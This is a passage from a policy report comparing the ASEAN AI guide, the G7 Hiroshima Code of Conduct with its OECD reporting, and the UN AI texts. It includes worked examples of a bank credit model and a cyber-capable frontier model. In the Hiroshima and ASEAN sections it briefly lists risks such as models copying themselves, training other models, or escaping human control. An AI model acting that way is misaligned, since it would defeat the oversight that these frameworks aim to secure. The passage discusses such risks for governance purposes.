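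The six risks are persuasive mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of private data, and bias. ASEAN (2025) makes recommendations in nine areas, including incident reporting, testing, content provenance (ways to establish where an image or text came from) and research on safety and alignment. Its intended readers differ from those of the first Guide. The recommendations are for policymakers at the ASEAN level, not national governments, and are often framed as areas "to explore". One is a common understanding of how developers, cloud providers, deployers and users share responsibility, which could lead to a voluntary framework. Another is a standard set of facts that developers would disclose about a model, similar to a food label. The 2025 text therefore gives companies fewer instructions than the 2024 one, although it covers more powerful systems.

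The expansion also has a page on "frontier risks", including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, loss of human control, and autonomous systems that pursue goals harmful to people. In January 2025 ASEAN considered these risks not yet widespread in the region and left them for future consideration. Even so, the seven governments that belong to both forums have endorsed a description of risks that APEC's ministers did not discuss in Chengdu.

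On 26 October 2025, ASEAN members adopted a declaration to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025) classifies the declaration under design and testing standards and lists ten implementing governments, not including Timor-Leste. Such a network could eventually provide the outside testing that the Guide lacks.

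### Uptake, and whether the Guide asks too little

There is little public evidence of how many companies use the Guide. Its six case studies don't show this, because they describe what organisations were doing before it came out. Three of the six are from Singapore, including the health technology company UCARE.AI, which had aligned its practices with Singapore's own earlier framework. The 2025 text adds four cases, including a Vietnamese and a Thai language model, but ASEAN also chose these as illustrations rather than surveying companies.

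National policy may also reflect the Guide's influence, since ASEAN encourages governments to consult it when they write their own rules. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam issued new AI guidelines or standards in early 2026, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Member States Advance National AI Ethics and Sectoral Guidance* (2026). Vietnam's ethics framework of 10 March is binding on state agencies and public service providers, and supports a national AI law. The Council links these steps to each country's own AI plans. These steps are consistent with some influence from the Guide but don't demonstrate it.

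A common objection to the Guide is that it is too lenient on business. ASEAN openly calls the Guide business-friendly in the title of an article in The ASEAN Magazine, *A Business-friendly ASEAN Guide for AI Ethics and Governance*. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the Guide with the EU's AI Act, which has compliance obligations and enforcement. The objection has merit because the company that profits from a system also rates its risk, and no outsider sees the rating.

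Supporters of the voluntary approach reply that binding regional rules would suit ASEAN badly because its members differ widely in what their companies and regulators can do. According to OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era*, Singapore received 80% of the region's venture funding for AI from 2015 to 2024. Other governments in the region want to catch up, and ASEAN (2024) cites an estimate by the consultancy Kearney that AI could add 10 to 18% to the region's GDP by 2030. The Guide also leaves national law in place, so a government that wants stricter rules can pass them, as Vietnam has done.

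This is a good reason to keep the Guide voluntary, but a weaker reason not to find out whether anyone follows it. ASEAN could ask companies to publish their completed questionnaires, or survey governments as the OECD does, without binding anyone. *From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024) discussed the Guide's use only four months after the Guide was released, and more than two years later the public evidence is still mostly anecdotal.

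All ASEAN members at the time took part in writing the Guide, and any organisation in the region can use it. It contains detailed advice for companies and broader advice for governments. Companies check their own practices against the Guide, with no outside assessor, certificate or duty to report. There is no penalty for ignoring it, since ASEAN recommends its provisions only "on voluntary basis".

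### A bank with a credit-scoring model

Singapore is the only economy in both APEC and ASEAN that has adhered to the OECD Principles. A bank there wants to decide on personal loans using a model that estimates from an applicant's income, debts and payment history whether they will repay.

Under the ASEAN Guide, the bank states what the model is for, puts named people in charge and assesses the risk before it collects any data. A wrongful refusal can damage someone's livelihood, and a model used on every application could repeat the same mistake thousands of times, but the bank can reverse a refusal if it notices the error. The Guide mentions creditworthiness as an area where badly managed AI could entrench discrimination, but it does not assign credit scoring a risk level. The bank could reasonably choose medium or high. If it chooses high, a loan officer should make each decision with the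 score as one input. If it chooses medium, the model could approve and refuse loans itself while staff monitor it and step in when needed.

The bank then checks that its data represent the people who will apply. It should avoid basing decisions on gender or ethnicity, but it may use them to test whether the model treats groups differently. It also has to look for proxies, such as a home address that reveals ethnicity. If an outside developer built the model, the bank's contract can require the developer to supply the necessary information.

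The bank should tell applicants that it uses AI and how the AI affects the decision. ASEAN's example of a useful explanation is telling a refused applicant that they would have been approved with 15% less debt. The bank should let applicants correct wrong data, and offer a human review if the model refused them on its own. It should also consider letting them opt out of the automated system. After launch, the bank monitors the model and retrains it if accuracy falls.

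The OECD Principles lead to many of the same duties in far fewer words. The bank should respect privacy and non-discrimination, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage risk at every phase. It should also give refused applicants the information they need to challenge the result. The bank can decide how to meet these duties, because the OECD text has no risk classes or questionnaire.

The OECD text also includes recommendations for Singapore's government, which should review whether its existing rules suit AI and adapt them where necessary. It should consider letting companies test systems in a controlled environment, and help workers whom AI displaces, who might include the bank's loan officers. The ASEAN advice would be the same for a bank in Malaysia, and the OECD's principles would still address the bank, but Malaysia's government has not undertaken to implement those principles.

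APEC's AI Initiative places no requirements on the bank. Singapore might offer the bank's staff AI training in the spirit of the Initiative, but the bank could launch the model without testing it or telling applicants about it and still be consistent with everything the leaders agreed in Gyeongju.

The two fuller texts would at least give the bank's managers a standard to follow and critics something specific to judge them against. Neither gives a refused applicant any rights, so an applicant who wants to contest the decision depends on the bank's goodwill or on national law, such as Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act of 2012 if the dispute is about personal data.

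## The G7 Hiroshima AI Process and the United Nations processes

The bank in the last example only uses an AI model. Dangers such as AI helping people make biological weapons depend far more on frontier developers, and the Group of Seven (G7) designed its Hiroshima AI Process mainly for them. The G7 consists of Canada, Japan and the United States, which are also in APEC, and France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. The European Union also takes part. The United Nations, by contrast, includes almost every state, and its AI texts are mostly for governments.

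### The Hiroshima Code of Conduct

Japan launched the process at the G7's Hiroshima summit in May 2023. On 30 October the leaders issued Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, according to the timeline in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The two texts share eleven points, and the Code explains in more detail what developers should do about each. In December 2023 the G7 added a version of the principles for everyone who builds or uses AI.

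In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, governments call on developers to:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before release
2. look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release
3. publish what their systems can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for
4. share information and report incidents
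5. adopt and disclose risk management policies
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks
8. prioritise research on safety and on risks to society
9. prioritise AI for problems such as climate change, health and education
10. help to develop international technical standards
11. manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property

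Under the first action, which is the most detailed, developers should test a system at several points, particularly before release, and use outside testers as well as their own. They should check whether it could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it could control physical systems, copy itself or train other models. APEC leaders covered none of this in the AI Initiative two years later.

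The G7 asks developers to restrict access to model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The G7 asks developers only to "work towards" reporting incidents to one another, governments, civil society and academics, and it did not define an incident, set a deadline or name an office to receive the reports.

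The Code also does not define the level of risk at which developers should stop. Under the Code, systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", and developers should not release those that pose substantial risks to safety, but each company decides whether its own model poses such risks. The Code is voluntary, and the G7 presents it as guidance for use while governments develop more lasting rules.

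### Reporting to the OECD

The G7 promised in the Code to develop ways of monitoring it, and gave this task to the OECD. After a trial with 20 organisations in 2024, the OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answered 39 questions in seven sections on risk evaluation, security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling of AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. The OECD publishes the answers in full under each company's name.

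The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in May 2026. By the end of November 2026, it had published 25 reports from the first round and 35 under version 2.0. Many organisations reported in both rounds.

| Location of the organisation | First round | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Other 17 APEC members | 0 | 0 |
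| Outside APEC | 6 | 14 |

More than half of the reports in each round therefore came from APEC members, but from only four of the 21. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have reported in both rounds. Many of the other reporting organisations are far from the frontier of AI development, such as a preparatory school in South Korea and the company that runs the Paris metro. OECD (2026) named Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI among more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report under the new version, but neither had a report on the list six months later.

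No Chinese developer has reported in either round. The first round's rules made this almost inevitable. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), organisations had to be based in an OECD member, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments linked to the OECD) or an adherent to the OECD AI Principles. China, Hong Kong and Taiwan were none of these. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now describes the scheme as open to organisations across the AI industry, but all three were still missing from the list in November 2026.

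### What the reports are worth

The OECD's own review of the first 20 reports found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave (OECD, 2025).

Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed developers, civil society groups and people who had helped design the framework. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described organisation-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and only one focused on models. Most did not clearly separate what a company already did from what it planned to do. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave results, such as error rates, that would let a reader judge whether the testing worked.

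The questions were part of the problem. Many were about whether a company had some practice, and a company could answer "yes" without explaining how the practice worked. Some of the largest developers also gave less detail than smaller ones and linked to their own policy documents instead. Links make it harder to compare companies, or to track one company over time if it later edits the page.

Bogen and colleagues still saw value in the exercise because writing a report can help a company find gaps in its own procedures and show prospective buyers of an AI system how the supplier manages risk. Both benefits are plausible, but they depend on companies answering honestly, and the OECD does not review or verify their submissions. It also warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the Code.

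Version 2.0 fixes some of the practical problems. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and companies that only deploy AI, and it covers agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It does not add an outside check, although Bogen and colleagues had suggested that companies at least disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined.

### The Friends Group

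Japan set up the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 for governments that support the "spirit" of the process. Fourteen APEC members belonged to it in October 2025, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications: Australia, Brunei, Canada, Chile, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand, the United States and Vietnam. Peru seems to have joined since. According to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), Peru's minister attended the group's March 2026 meeting, where Brazil was the only observer.

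At least 15 of APEC's 21 members thus support a process whose central text is about testing and securing advanced models. They include Brunei, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, which have not adhered to the OECD AI Principles or accepted the G20 version. However, joining requires little of a government. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) lists voluntary seminars, training and studies in its action plan, much like the DESG's projects. As one of these activities, Japan and Singapore plan to compare the Code point by point with the expanded ASEAN Guide, which could be useful in Southeast Asia.

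### Where the process stands in late 2026

At the G7's Evian summit in June 2026, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea of an international AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

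The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October under a French chair. The chair's statement named cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control as risks, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before release, and saw a need for a coordinated way to share information about incidents. They also considered a high-level group to connect the four G7 channels that now deal with parts of the problem, but did not decide to create one. South Korea attended only the session on protecting young people online, so the only APEC governments in the discussion of frontier AI were the three that belong to the G7.

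Four weeks later, the same three governments endorsed the Shenzhen technology statement, which mentions safety only in connection with workplaces. The contrast suggests that the choice of forum matters as well as the US government's views. The comparison is imperfect because a chair's statement needs less agreement than a leaders' text.

On 9 November Canada's Prime Minister also published the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which opens with a reference to a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available.

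Seven governments and the EU run the Hiroshima process, and a much wider group supports it. The governments and the EU ask developers of advanced AI to follow the eleven actions in a code of conduct and, if they wish, to report on them. The OECD collects the reports, but nobody checks them. A developer that ignores the code faces no penalty under it and may just be absent from the OECD's list, as Meta is.

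### The United Nations texts

In 2024 the United States and China each led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI. The US resolution, adopted on 21 March, was the Assembly's first on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and presented such systems as a means to sustainable development. The Chinese resolution, adopted on 1 July, focused on helping countries, especially developing ones, build AI skills and infrastructure.

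The Assembly adopted both resolutions by consensus. *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that 123 countries co-sponsored the first, including China, and 145 co-sponsored the second, including all the G7 members. The United States and China therefore co-sponsored each other's resolutions. As in APEC, they could agree fairly easily on skills and on the benefits of AI. Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI.

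In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy, as an annex to a broader text called the Pact for the Future. The Compact covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI. Its main institutional commitment on AI was to create a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted the terms for the panel and the meeting by consensus.

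The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and write a summary report every year. The report should be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but should not tell governments which laws to pass.

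The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society to discuss AI policy, and it receives the Panel's report. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Dialogue can spread ideas and put pressure on governments but cannot make rules for states or companies.

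### American and Chinese positions at the UN

American support for UN work on AI did not last. The United States let the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue pass in August 2025, but a month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that Washington rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI governance. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and China voted in favour.

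China has long wanted the UN to have a larger role. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. A larger UN role suits China because it has no seat in the G7 and can expect support from many developing countries in the General Assembly. It has also built an alternative outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

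The General Assembly prefers consensus but can vote when consensus fails, so the American objection did not stop the Panel. In APEC, the same objection would have blocked it. But a majority vote cannot make the United States cooperate. Most leading frontier developers are American, and without US government support the Panel may find it harder to get information they have not published.

### Taiwan's place

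Taiwan has had no seat at the UN since 1971, when the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. It cannot co-sponsor a resolution, vote on the Panel's members or speak as a member state in the Dialogue. In APEC, however, Taiwan can block a text by objecting to it, just as the United States or China can.

Taiwan belongs to APEC but not to the UN. This matters more for AI than for many other subjects, because Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. APEC is one of the few intergovernmental forums where Taiwan is a member and its officials discuss AI policy with American and Chinese officials. Hong Kong also has its own seat in APEC but not at the UN, where China represents it. The other 19 APEC members belong to both organisations.

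All 193 UN member states can take part in the General Assembly's work on AI. The resolutions and the Compact call on governments to cooperate, support poorer countries and promote trustworthy AI, but contain few specific requests for developers. The Panel studies AI but does not check whether governments or companies follow these texts. The texts are not legally binding, and states face no penalty for failing to act on them.

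### A frontier developer about to release a model

An American frontier developer might finish a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. It could help companies repair their systems, but also help criminals break into them.

Under the Hiroshima Code, a developer should test a model before release and let outsiders test it too. The testers would measure how much the model helps with a real cyberattack and check for the other listed risks, including weapons and self-copying. If the model helps attackers a great deal, the developer should reduce the risk, perhaps by blocking some requests or giving access only to security firms. The developer should also protect the weights from theft and, at release, publish the evaluations, the model's limits and the results of the adversarial testing.

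Much less of this would reach the OECD. In its report, the developer would explain how it identifies risks, who tests its models, how it secures the weights and how it handles incidents. It would not have to include the new model's test results, and it could file the report months after the release, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and only encourages yearly updates. According to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, Anthropic publishes evaluation results for its models on its own website and uses the framework to report on how it carries out its safety policy.

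If criminals misused the model a month later, the developer should record the incident and share what it learned with other developers and, where appropriate, with the authorities. The OECD would not investigate, and nobody in the G7 process could order the developer to withdraw the model.

The UN Panel could bring together published studies on whether models of this kind help attackers more than defenders, say how strong the evidence is and identify what researchers do not yet know. A government without its own AI experts could use that assessment to decide how to protect its hospitals or power grid. But the Panel has no right to test the new model or demand the developer's data, and its yearly report would probably come too late to affect the release.

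A Chinese developer would probably not report under the Hiroshima framework, since no Chinese company has so far. The Panel could still cover its model, especially if the developer had published the weights and independent researchers had studied them.

The DESG has no channel for either kind of information. It could invite the developer to speak at a policy dialogue, and a member could propose a workshop on AI and cybersecurity. But the group has no questionnaire for developers, no office that receives test results or incident reports, and no scientific body to assess them. Japanese officials who wanted to warn the other APEC members about a dangerous flaw in the model would have to contact them directly or wait for the next meeting.
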